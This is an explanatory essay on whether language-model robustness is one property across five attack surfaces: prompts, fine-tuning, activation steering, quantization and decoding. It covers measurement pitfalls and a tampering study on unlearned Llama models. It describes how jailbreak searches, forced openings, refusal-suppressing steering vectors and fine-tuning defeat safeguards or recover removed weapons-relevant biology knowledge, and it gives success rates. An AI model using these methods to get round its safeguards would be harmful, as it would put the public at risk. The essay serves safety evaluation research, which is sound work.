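# Is the robustness of a language model one property or many? Evidence across attack surfaces

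## The five attack surfaces and what "one property" could mean

A large language model is a neural network trained on a large amount of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Companies train these models further to make chat assistants, and part of that training teaches them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon or breaking into a computer network. A model is robust to the extent that it still refuses when people try to get around this training. People can reword the request, retrain the model a little, interfere with its internal signals as it runs, store it at lower precision, or change how it selects each token. Whether a model that resists one of these attacks also resists the others is an empirical question, and the answer determines how much anyone can learn from testing only one.

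### How a chat model comes to refuse

The simplest way to teach refusal is by example. Developers collect prompts with good replies, mix in some harmful prompts paired with polite refusals, and adjust the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour) until replies like these become more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a reply made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, training minimises

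$$-\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

averaged over the whole collection, where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to each token. Nothing in the formula mentions harm. A refusal is just one more kind of text to imitate, and it doesn't take many of them: *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up about 5% of the training pairs and the model then replied safely to about 95% of harmful prompts.

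Developers can also train on comparisons between better and worse replies, or on written reasoning that justifies a decision to refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared three training methods on three models of eight or nine billion weights and found that the choice of method changed how the network computes a refusal. No method produced refusals that were at once spread over many components, harmless to general ability and easy to correct with small edits.

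One suspected weakness lies in the first few words of a reply. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, split the probability of a reply into two factors:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_{\le k} \mid x)\cdot P(y_{>k} \mid x, y_{\le k})$$

The left-hand factor covers the first $k$ tokens, where a safety-trained model faced with a harmful request will probably begin with an apology. The other factor covers the rest of the response. Under a hypothesis adopted from earlier work, safety training mostly changes the opening, so a model that has begun with "Sure" tends to keep complying.

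A company that hosts its own model can also put a filter in front of it to block harmful prompts. *Every Sample Counts* (2026) treats such filters and trained refusal as separate families of safeguards. The distinction matters here because someone who downloads a model can run it without a filter.

### What attack success rate measures

The usual measure of robustness is attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils under a given attack. Somebody or something has to decide what counts as fulfilling a request. That judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another language model. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write a common version for $n$ requests $q_i$, each with up to $K$ attempts, as

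$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\exists\, t \le K : J(q_i, y_{it}) = 1\right]$$

where $y_{it}$ is the reply on attempt $t$ and the judge $J$ returns 1 for harmful compliance. A request therefore counts as a success if any single attempt gets through. An attack that works once in a hundred independent tries scores 1% with one attempt and about 60% with ninety, although the attack itself is no better.

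The judge can matter even more. In the same experiments, which ran eight prompt attacks against three small models, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic scored 96.0% when the judge only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a language model graded whether the replies were specific and convincing. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 final replies had only translated the request back into English. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) reports judges' false positive rates because every false positive inflates the ASR.

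*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that two attack success rates (ASRs) can be compared if the quantities behind them are worth comparing and the rates measure those quantities accurately. Its example of a failure is a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one. The paper leaves out attacks on weights because they need a different set-up, but comparison is even harder there, because the budget of a prompt attack is a number of queries and the budget of a fine-tuning attack is a number of examples and training steps. A model with an ASR of 5% under a prompt attack and 40% under a fine-tuning attack isn't necessarily eight times weaker against fine-tuning. It is safer to rank several models within each surface, using the same judge and budget for all of them, and then see whether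 the rankings agree.

Heavy retraining can remove much of a model's knowledge along with its refusals. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) therefore reports the most harmful result among attacks that lower the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by at most a tenth.

### The five surfaces

An attack surface is a part of a model, or of its use, that an attacker or an ordinary change can alter.

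| Surface | What changes | Access needed | Can it happen without an attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | The text the model receives | A chat window or programming interface | No: a prompt attack is deliberate |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training | A downloaded or leaked copy, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Yes: training on harmless data can weaken refusal |
| Activation steering | Internal activations while the model runs | Control of the software that runs the model | Yes: developers steer models to be more helpful or to follow a format |
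| Quantization | The numerical precision of the weights | A copy of the weights | Yes: routine 4-bit copies save memory |
| Decoding | The rule for choosing each output token | Sampling settings, repeated queries, or an interface that accepts a forced opening | Yes: ordinary default settings already involve chance |

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, make the main distinction in this table, between attacks on the input and tampering attacks, which modify weights or activations. Tampering requires more access, but the attacker doesn't always need to download the model, because some companies let customers fine-tune closed models online. Hossain and colleagues also distinguish tampering by intent. It can be accidental, as when a hospital fine-tunes a model on its own harmless documents and the model loses some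 of its refusals, or deliberate, as when someone trains a model on harmful answers.

Activation steering is the least familiar of the five. Each layer of a model passes on a long list of numbers, called activations, as it processes text. Steering adds a fixed vector to them, replacing an activation $h$ with $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength. An attacker can choose $v$ to suppress refusal. Xiong and colleagues showed that a developer can also weaken refusal by mistake. They built a vector from 100 harmless instructions to reduce needless refusals, then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests with no prompt attack. ASR on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, rose from 2% to 38.5%. Even a vector meant only to produce JSON, a data format, raised ASR on the older Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0% to 11.5%.

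A 4-bit number can take only sixteen values, so 4-bit quantization rounds every weight in a model. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) lists quantization, random noise and hardware faults as changes that may be enough to degrade safety behaviour without an adversary. This claim leaves open how often that happens and in which models.

Decoding attacks are harder to classify. They change neither the weights nor the request, and any user who can ask the same question twice can use some of them. A forced opening, or prefill, targets the first few tokens directly. The user supplies the start of the reply and the model continues it, which requires either an interface that permits this or the user's own copy of the model.

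### Three meanings of "one property"

Calling robustness one property could mean three things. It could mean that models that resist one attack better than others also resist a second attack better, which is correlation across models. It could mean that different attacks succeed through the same internal mechanism. Or it could mean that training a model to resist one attack makes it resist another, which is defence transfer. These claims are often true together, but none of them guarantees the others.

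Models can rank in the same order on every attack surface simply because some developers do more defence work than others. Suppose a careful developer builds a separate defence for every surface, an average one does half as much, and a careless one does nothing. Their models have attack success rates of 5%, 30% and 60% under a prompt attack and 40%, 70% and 95% under fine-tuning, so the order is the same for both. But if the careful developer dropped the prompt defence, the prompt attack's success rate on its model could rise to 60% while the fine-tuning rate stayed at 40%. The two attacks might also work through entirely different parts of the network.

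Now suppose that a prompt attack and activation steering both work by weakening the same internal signal. A developer trains the model to recognise strange-looking prompts before they can affect that signal. This stops the prompt attack, but steering still works as well as before because it acts on the signal directly. If only some developers take this precaution, it will change how models rank on the prompt attack but not how they rank on steering. The two attacks then share a mechanism, even though the defence doesn't transfer and the rankings don't correlate.

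Results from a real model roughly fit this pattern, though they can't establish the cause. *The Geometry of Refusal* (2026) reports an ASR on Llama-3.1-8B of 5% for an automated search that adds an optimised string to the prompt, and 95% for steering. The search ran for only 100 steps, while Nguyen, Menon and colleagues allowed the same method 250, so the 5% may understate the model's vulnerability to it. The 90-point gap still shows that the model's good score on the prompt test was a poor guide to its behaviour under steering.

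Defence transfer can also occur without a shared mechanism or a consistent ranking of models. Suppose a developer removes dangerous knowledge from the training data, leaving little to extract. This could halve the harm from both prompt attacks and fine-tuning, even if prompts bypass refusal and fine-tuning overwrites it. If one model had ASRs of 60% under prompts and 90% under fine-tuning, halving them would give 30% and 45%. If a second model had 80% and 70%, it would end up with 40% and 35%. The first model would still be more robust to prompts, and the second more robust to fine-tuning.

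A buyer choosing between finished models mostly needs correlation, which would let a cheap test replace an expensive one, while a developer deciding what to train against needs transfer. The claims also require different evidence. Correlation requires testing many models under the same attacks; a claim about mechanism requires measurements or interventions inside the network; and transfer requires comparing results before and after a defence is added, on an attack it did not target. Even a perfect correlation would not show whether the best model is good enough. In the example of the three developers, the best model still fulfils 40% of harmful requests after fine-tuning.

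### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers met a version of this problem in 2019, with networks that label pictures. An attacker can alter a picture slightly so that the network mislabels it. The standard defence, adversarial training, is to generate altered pictures during training and train the network to label them correctly. But an attacker can alter a picture in many ways, such as changing every pixel a little ($\ell_\infty$ noise), limiting the total change while allowing large changes to a few pixels ($\ell_1$ noise), or rotating the whole image.

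Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that resistance to one kind of perturbation can rule out resistance to another. Their toy task has a label of $+1$ or $-1$, one strong feature that usually equals the label, and many weak features that are each only slightly correlated with it. A classifier that relies on the strong feature withstands tiny changes to every feature, but a large change to that one feature flips its answer. Adding up the weak features instead protects against a large change to a single feature, but leaves the classifier vulnerable to tiny changes to all of them. Any classifier's error rate on this task, averaged over the two attacks, is at least one half, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

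The conflict between kinds of robustness was milder on real images than in the theorem. On CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs, a network trained against $\ell_\infty$ noise labelled 71.0% of images correctly under that noise, but only 16.4% when the attacker could choose either $\ell_\infty$ or $\ell_1$ noise for each image. Training against $\ell_1$ noise carried over much better, and that network still labelled 53.4% correctly under $\ell_\infty$ noise, where an undefended network got none right. So transfer can run mostly in one direction, which a single figure for "transfer between A and B" would hide. Tramèr and Boneh also found that networks trained against several attacks labelled most images correctly under either every kind of alteration or none, perhaps because some images are easier to classify.

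*Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested 32 attacks of five types on networks trained against each type in turn. Training against strong elastic warping generally improved accuracy on warped images and lowered it against every other type. Training against $\ell_2$ noise, which limits the overall size of the change, did slightly worse than $\ell_\infty$ training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks and better on all the rest. The paper also warned that a badly chosen range of attack strengths can make one type look stronger than it is. Later that year, *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced four new attacks and found that existing defences gave little protection against attacks not used in training. *RobustBench* (2020), a leaderboard of defended image classifiers, warns that a good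 score does not guarantee safety in deployment, because its tests may not represent all realistic threats.

These experiments give a reason to doubt that defences transfer between attacks. They are much weaker evidence about correlation across models, since they didn't test whether a large, varied collection of networks would rank alike under different attacks. All the attacks also changed the input. A language model's attack surfaces differ more from one another than $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ noise do, which might make transfer rarer still. But a chat model's refusal is a narrower behaviour than object recognition and could have a more central point of failure.

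### Why it matters now

A company that keeps its weights private decides which surfaces outsiders can reach. Once it publishes them, anyone with suitable hardware can reach all five, and the company can't make others apply later fixes to their copies. Open-weight models are no longer far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December 2026 the best downloadable model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that a publicly available closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. For skills relevant to cyberattacks, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts the gap at six to seven months.

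Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 before release did not include tampering attacks, although anyone who downloaded the models could tamper with them. A safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting) would need some reason to think that a model that passes prompt tests would also resist tampering.

*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When it was forced to begin with the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests. The 0.3% comes from plain requests rather than a serious prompt attack, so these results can't show whether resistance to prompt attacks goes with resistance to decoding manipulation. They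 do show that a low rate of compliance with direct requests is not a measure of robustness.

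## How to measure correlation between attack surfaces

A study of several attack surfaces produces a table with one row per model and one column per attack. Each cell usually holds an attack success rate (ASR). If the models that resist one attack better also resist another better, the two columns will rise and fall together. Take five invented models that each face 200 harmful requests per attack:

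| Model | Prompt ASR | Fine-tuning ASR |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 84% |
| B | 20% | 82% |
| C | 30% | 85% |
| D | 40% | 83% |
| E | 50% | 86% |

The usual measure of whether two columns move together is the Pearson correlation,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})(y_i-\bar{y})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2 \, \sum_i (y_i-\bar{y})^2}}$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two ASRs of model $i$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ are the column averages. It runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when models above average in one column tend to be above average in the other. Here the averages are 30 and 84, so the products in the numerator are 0, 20, 0, −10 and 40, which add up to 50. The squared deviations add up to 1,000 for the prompt attack and 10 for fine-tuning, so $r = 50/\sqrt{1000 \times 10} = 0.5$.

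Pearson correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, and a single extreme model can dominate it. Spearman correlation applies the same formula to ranks, so only the order of the models matters. The fine-tuning ranks are 3, 1, 4, 2 and 5, and the Spearman correlation is also 0.5. Kendall correlation is based on pairs of models. Seven of the ten pairs have the same order in both columns and three have the opposite order, which gives $(7-3)/10 = 0.4$. Kendall's measure is probably the easiest for a buyer to interpret, since 0.4 means that in 70% of pairs, the model that did better on the prompt test also did better under fine-tuning.

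This correlation of 0.5 is almost no evidence that the two attack surfaces are related. A rate $p$ measured from $n$ requests has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 2.6 percentage points for a rate of 84% and 200 requests. The five fine-tuning figures have a standard deviation of only 1.6 points, so five equally vulnerable models could easily have produced them. If model E had fulfilled eight fewer requests, its ASR would have been 82% and the correlation would have been −0.36. Even if the fine-tuning column were pure noise, five models would show a correlation of at least 0.5 about one time in five.

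### What principal components can show

Eleven attacks make 55 pairs of columns. At the usual 5% significance threshold, two or three of those pairs would seem to correlate even if all the attacks were unrelated. Researchers therefore often summarise the whole table with principal component analysis (PCA). The first component is the weighted sum of the columns on which the models differ most. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying uncorrelated with the earlier ones. If $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the models' scores on component $k$, that component explains a share $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$ of the total variance.

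When three components explain most of the variance in eleven columns, three numbers per model are enough to rebuild most of the table. But this doesn't show that robustness is one property. Suppose the eleven attacks fall into three independent groups, and all the attacks within a group give identical results. Three components would then explain 100% of the variance, but knowing a model's score in one group wouldn't help predict its score in another.

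In PCA, the first component's share of the variance also depends on how the columns are scaled. For models A to E, the share is 99% on the raw figures, because the prompt ASRs vary much more than the fine-tuning ASRs. Rescaling both columns to the same variance reduces it to 75%, the share for any two equal-variance columns with a correlation of 0.5.

Small tables also inflate the share of variance that a few components explain. With four models, three components explain all the variance, even if the table contains random numbers. In a jailbreaking experiment with nine models and eleven attacks, Che and colleagues found that three components explained 96% of the variance, but they found no clear evidence of a reliable correlation between tampering and prompt attacks.

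One way to check is parallel analysis, which runs the same calculation on many random tables of the same size and keeps only the components that explain more variance than their random counterparts. Such checks are rare in some fields. *PCAtest*, which introduced software for them, reviewed 155 papers published in PeerJ's journals in 2021 and found none that tested whether its PCA as a whole was significant.

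*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) estimated how 134 models performed on eight safety benchmarks and applied factor analysis, a relative of PCA that looks for hidden traits behind correlated scores. One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three 77%. Parallel analysis supported two or three factors, depending on the version. None of the benchmarks involved tampering, so the result can't settle how attack surfaces relate, but it counts against using a single safety score even for ordinary prompts.

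Naming the factors behind a correlation is risky, because tests can correlate strongly even when the proposed explanation is wrong. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that an earlier model of language models' abilities, with factors such as "Reasoning", scored 0.70 on a standard index of fit, below the 0.90 minimum for an acceptable model.

### Ceilings and noise

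Fine-tuning broke all five invented models more than 80% of the time, a ceiling effect that left little room for their scores to differ. A longer training run might take all five to 100%, and the correlation would then be undefined because its denominator would be zero. The models could still differ greatly in how much training it takes to break them. Floor effects cause the same problem. If a weak prompt attack succeeds between 0% and 2% of the time on every model, the way it ranks the models is mostly luck.

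In the test-design framework that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used, the information that one request provides about a model is $a^2P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the probability that the model passes and $a$ measures how sharply the request separates strong models from weak ones. The factor $P(1-P)$ is 0.25 when a model passes half the time, and less than a fifth of that when it passes 5% or 95% of the time.

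Psychologists ran into the same problem with people. *The reliability paradox* (Hedge, Powell and Sumner, 2017) tested students twice, three weeks apart, on well-known tasks such as the Stroop task, where people identify the colour of a word that may spell a different colour. A mismatch slows down nearly everyone, so the effect replicates easily. But people differ so little in how much they slow down that the task is poor at ranking them. Similarly, an attack that breaks every model is a convincing demonstration but a poor way to measure how models differ in robustness.

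Reliability, in this sense, is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from real differences:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_{\text{true}}}{V_{\text{true}} + V_{\text{error}}}$$

Unreliable scores weaken the correlation that a study can expect to observe, according to a formula that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \sqrt{\text{reliability}_x \times \text{reliability}_y}$$

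Suppose that models' true prompt ASRs average 30% with a standard deviation of 10 points, and their true fine-tuning ASRs average 84% with a standard deviation of 2.1 points. With 200 requests per attack, the reliabilities are about 0.9 and 0.4. A true correlation of 0.8 would then appear as $0.8 \times \sqrt{0.9 \times 0.4} = 0.48$. A reader could easily conclude that the two surfaces are only loosely related. Raising the second reliability to 0.9 would take about 2,700 requests per model. A milder fine-tuning attack that spreads out the models' ASRs would probably need fewer requests.

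In principle, researchers can use the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. But they need a decent estimate of reliability, and in the five-model example the fine-tuning figures vary less than chance alone would predict. The estimated reliability is therefore zero, and the correction can't be made. Noise can also raise the correlation in a single study. Hedge and colleagues point out that if journals favour significant findings, published correlations may be too high on average, even though noise typically lowers correlations.

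An error estimate based only on the number of requests misses some of the noise in the scores. Fine-tuning again with a different random seed can produce a different model, and sampled replies vary between attempts. Giving every model the same requests helps, because an easy set then raises all the scores together, but it doesn't remove these other sources of error.

### Too few models, or too many relatives

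Even with perfect measurements, a handful of models gives only an imprecise estimate of the correlation across models in general. The standard way to calculate a confidence interval is to convert the correlation $r$ to $z = \operatorname{artanh}(r)$, which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for $n$ independent models, compute the interval for $z$, and convert its endpoints back. For nine models and an observed correlation of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.25, a weak negative relationship, to 0.87, a very strong positive one. At the same observed correlation, the interval excludes zero only with 16 or more models.

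The formula assumes that the models are independent. If each row of the five-model table is repeated to appear thirteen times, the table has 65 rows and the correlation is still 0.5. But the interval narrows from between −0.68 and 0.96 to between 0.29 and 0.66, although no new models have been tested. Checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) aren't exact copies, but they share most of their training, and so do models that different people have fine-tuned from the same original. For this reason, Che and colleagues, whose main experiment used 65 relatives of one model, don't treat their p values as formal tests.

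Using models from many developers solves that problem but creates another, because careful developers may defend every surface separately. Suppose one developer's three models have prompt ASRs of 10%, 20% and 30% and fine-tuning ASRs of 50%, 45% and 40%. A second developer's models have prompt ASRs of 50%, 60% and 70% and fine-tuning ASRs of 90%, 85% and 80%. The correlation is 0.83 across all six models but −1 within each developer. The first figure is useful to someone choosing between the two developers. The second would worry an engineer at either one, because the models with lower prompt ASRs have higher fine-tuning ASRs.

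General capability may be a common cause as well. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found that one factor explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten capability benchmarks. If more capable models are better at recognising disguised requests and also have stronger defences against fine-tuning, the two kinds of resistance will correlate without any direct link. *Safetywashing* (2024) offers a way to check. It takes the first principal component of several capability benchmarks as a capability score and calculates the Spearman correlation between that score and each safety benchmark.

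Researchers can go a step further and remove the part of a correlation that capability accounts for. If $c$ stands for capability, the partial correlation is

$$r_{xy \cdot c} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xc}\,r_{yc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xc}^2)(1-r_{yc}^2)}}$$

If resistance to prompts and resistance to fine-tuning correlate at 0.5 with each other, and each correlates at 0.7 with capability, their partial correlation controlling for capability is only 0.02. Even though capability accounts for nearly all of the original 0.5, a buyer can still use it to predict one kind of resistance from the other, as long as the new models come from a similar population.

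A general tendency to refuse is another possible cause, which studies of attacks can easily miss. A model that refuses almost everything may look robust on several surfaces at once. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that models which scored well on two benchmarks of harmful requests tended to score badly on a benchmark of harmless requests that look harmful, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. Any study that correlates ASRs should therefore also report how often each model refuses harmless requests.

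### Judges and attack budgets

If a judge made the same mistakes on every model, the errors would do little harm to a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues show what happens otherwise. For a true success rate $\alpha$, the expected ASR is

$$\text{TPR} \cdot \alpha + \text{FPR} \cdot (1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. In their example, two systems each have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. But it has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first, against 90% and 30% on the second. It therefore gives the two equally safe systems ASRs of 46% and 60%.

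Judge errors can create a correlation as well as hide one. If a judge mistakes one model's wordy refusals for compliance, that model's ASR may rise under both the prompt attack and fine-tuning. The errors in the two ASRs are then related, so the formula for attenuation, which requires unrelated errors, no longer applies.

A judge's error rate depends heavily on which replies it grades. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* found that the judge from HarmBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, agreed with people on 88.3% of replies in a sample that included plain refusals. In *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the same judge was right on only 45% of replies from Llama-3.1-8B to direct requests and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. That study collected 6,642 human labels, but only for replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left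 out the easy cases, so the low figures don't measure judges' overall accuracy, but they do suggest that borderline replies, which often decide a close ranking, are hard to judge. In one comparison, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt had the highest ASR before the researchers corrected for false positives and the lowest afterward.

The correlation between two attacks can also depend on the budget each is given, because changing the budget can reorder the models. A stronger attack that added 30 points to every model's success rate would leave $r$ unchanged, but real increases may not be uniform. Suppose model F always fulfils the same 12% of requests and never fulfils the rest, while model G has a 5% chance of fulfilling any request on each attempt. F looks worse with one attempt, at 12% against 5%, but after fifty attempts F is still at 12% and G has reached 92%. A correlation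 between "the prompt attack" and fine-tuning could therefore change sign depending on whether a study allowed one attempt or fifty.

Published studies differ on nearly all of these choices. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, list evaluations that used only 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, often without explaining the selection. With 150 requests and 75 successes, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%, even if the judge makes no errors.

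The same automated prompt search had an attack success rate (ASR) of 71% to 85% against Llama-3.1-8B, across set-ups that differed slightly in the conversation template, the filter on allowed characters, and the precision of the weights. Each figure came from only 100 requests, so some of the spread may be chance. The lowest came from the 8-bit version of the model, which may mean only that the search worked less well on it. In a second test, on the older Llama-2-7B, the ASR fell from 91% to 63% when the software mishandled one invisible space at the start of the reply. In a table comparing models, a mistake like this would make one family look 28 points more robust than it was.

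In a larger comparison, Beyer and colleagues had two commonly used judges score more than five million replies from ten attacks on 25 models. The gap between the judges' attack success rates reached 25 points for some attacks and 24 points for some models. They also re-examined a published comparison between OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An automated judge gave the two models safety scores of about 88% and 79%, a highly significant difference. With human labels the scores were 92% and 90%, a difference that is not statistically significant with 313 requests.

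Beyer and colleagues concede that small, noisy studies can still detect large effects, and that machine learning has often made progress with flawed measures. This is a fair defence of research on new attacks, where a rise in attack success rate from 5% to 90% is hard to attribute to noise or flawed measurement. The defence is weaker for correlations, because they depend on differences between models rather than on the average success rate.

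### What a sound cross-surface study would need

Thirty models from separate families would be a reasonable start. An observed correlation of 0.5 would then have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.17 to 0.73, which is wide but excludes zero. Researchers could add several versions of some models to see whether the pattern holds within a family, as long as they treat each family as a single unit when calculating the uncertainty.

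A study would need two or three attacks on each surface, so that it can compare the correlation between surfaces with the correlation within each one. If two prompt attacks correlate at only 0.4 with each other, then a correlation of 0.4 between a prompt attack and a fine-tuning attack is not evidence that the surfaces are separate.

Researchers could use pilot runs to set each attack's budget so that most models have an attack success rate (ASR) well away from 0% and 100%. Better still, they could record the ASR at several budgets, or the number of queries or training steps needed to reach an ASR of 50%. Either would preserve differences between models that are lost when their ASRs are all close to 100%. Researchers would use the same requests and budgets for every model, and repeat some attacks from scratch to estimate reliability. They could then publish the correlation corrected for unreliability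 next to the raw one.

People would have to check the judge on every combination of attack and model. Beyer and colleagues suggest about 100 manual checks for a new attack or defence. Doing that many for each combination of thirty models and six attacks would require 18,000 labels, nearly three times as many as *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected. Checking 35 replies per combination would require 6,300, which seems feasible, though it would only catch large errors.

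The most useful test would be to fit the relationship between prompt and fine-tuning ASRs on some families, use it to predict the fine-tuning ASRs of the others, and report the typical error in percentage points. If guessing the average fine-tuning ASR does just as well, the prompt test can't replace the fine-tuning test, however high the correlation in the original table.

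## Eleven attacks on the same sixty-five models

The closest to such a study is an experiment by Che and colleagues, who ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on 65 versions of one model. They mostly studied unlearning (training meant to remove specific knowledge from a model), and used the attacks to try to recover that knowledge. Only a smaller experiment, with nine models, tested refusal.

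### The models, the attacks and the score

All 65 versions started out as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The researchers wanted it to forget biology that could help someone make a weapon, and to keep everything else it knew. Unlearning methods usually balance these two aims in one formula, which Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write as

$$\min_\theta \; \ell_f(\theta; D_f) + \lambda\, \ell_r(\theta; D_r)$$

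where $D_f$ is the text to forget, $D_r$ is text that the model should still handle well, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second aim counts. Che and colleagues used 1,600 passages from biology papers as the text to forget and up to 1,600 passages of Wikipedia text as the text to retain.

Their eight methods differ mainly in how they make the model forget. Gradient difference (GradDiff) trains the model to predict the biology text badly. Random misdirection (RMU) disturbs the model's activations on that text, and representation rerouting (RR) turns them in a direction unrelated to the original one. Tamper attack resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training. The researchers saved eight evenly spaced checkpoints from each method's training, 64 in all, and added a TAR model that its developers had already released.

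The study used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions, to test how much knowledge remained in each model. Guessing scores 25%, and the original model scored 70%. Success was how many percentage points an attack raised a model's accuracy, so this part of the study needed no judge.

Three of the five prompt attacks searched automatically for a string of tokens that raises accuracy when added to the question. GCG and AutoPrompt use gradients to guide the search, while BEAST uses the probability the model assigns to the text. In PAIR, a second language model proposes a string and repeatedly revises it. The fifth attack was a short passage that the researchers wrote by hand.

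Two of the tampering attacks added an optimised disturbance, one to the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input tokens) and the other to the activations at the fifth layer. A third pruned the 15% of weights that seemed least important. The other three fine-tuned the model, one on benign Wikipedia text and two on biology papers. One of the biology attacks changed all the weights, and the other used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

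Every attack had to be universal, meaning that one string or one change had to work for all the questions. A search tailored to one question can force the right letter without showing that the model knew the answer. But the rule probably handicaps the prompt attacks, since a real attacker can tailor a prompt to each request. PAIR normally does this, so the researchers had to adapt it.

Some checkpoints had forgotten the biology only because training had ruined them. To give these less influence, the researchers weighted each model $M'$ by an unlearning score,

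$$S(M') = \frac{[W(M) - W(M')] - [U(M) - U(M')]}{W(M) - W_{\text{guess}}}$$

where $M$ is the original model, $W$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio and $U$ is an average of three tests of general ability. The best RR checkpoint lowered $W$ from 0.70 to 0.26 and $U$ from about 0.65 to 0.64, so its score is $(0.44 - 0.01)/0.45 = 0.96$. TAR lowered $W$ almost as far, to 0.28, but $U$ fell to 0.27 because the model could barely write fluent text, and its score is 0.09.

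### What the attacks recovered

For each method, the checkpoint with the highest unlearning score gave these accuracies on WMDP-Bio:

| Method | Unlearning score | No attack | Best prompt attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.00 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RR | 0.96 | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| ELM | 0.95 | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| PB&J | 0.85 | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| RMU | 0.84 | 26% | 34% | 57% |
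| RepNoise | 0.78 | 29% | 30% | 65% |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 0.73 | 32% | 39% | 64% |
| GradDiff | 0.17 | 25% | 27% | 67% |
| TAR | 0.09 | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering recovered more than 30 points from each of RR, PB&J and RepNoise, although all three seemed to have worked almost perfectly when tested with prompt attacks alone. The prompt column also has a floor effect, because five of the eight methods gained only one or two points under the best of five attacks. The original model gained five points although it had forgotten nothing, so gains this small may only mean that the prompt helped with the format of the test.

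These eight rows are too few to show whether the two kinds of resistance are correlated. The gains from the best prompt attack and the best tampering attack have a Pearson correlation of about 0.41, but removing ELM and TAR changes it to −0.62. The full set of 65 checkpoints gives a more stable estimate, although the checkpoints aren't independent.

### Which attacks rise and fall together

Across the 65 models, correlations between the prompt attacks ranged from 0.78 to 0.97. A model that revealed more knowledge under the hand-written passage also tended to reveal more under a gradient-guided search, although the two methods have little in common. The tampering attacks correlated less with the prompt attacks and with one another. The LoRA and full fine-tuning attacks correlated less with each other than the prompt attacks did with the activation attacks. The tampering attacks share a kind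 of access to the model, but they don't seem to exploit a single kind of weakness.

The researchers also grouped the attacks by the similarity of their results. Attacks with similar algorithms mostly fell into the same groups, but pruning and benign fine-tuning surprisingly grouped with the prompt attacks that don't use gradients. One possible explanation, which the experiment didn't test, is that all of these are fairly mild disturbances, and none changes the weights specifically to recover the deleted biology knowledge. Any of them might recover some of that knowledge from a model that has only loosely suppressed it, while fine-tuning on biology papers recovers it from nearly every model.

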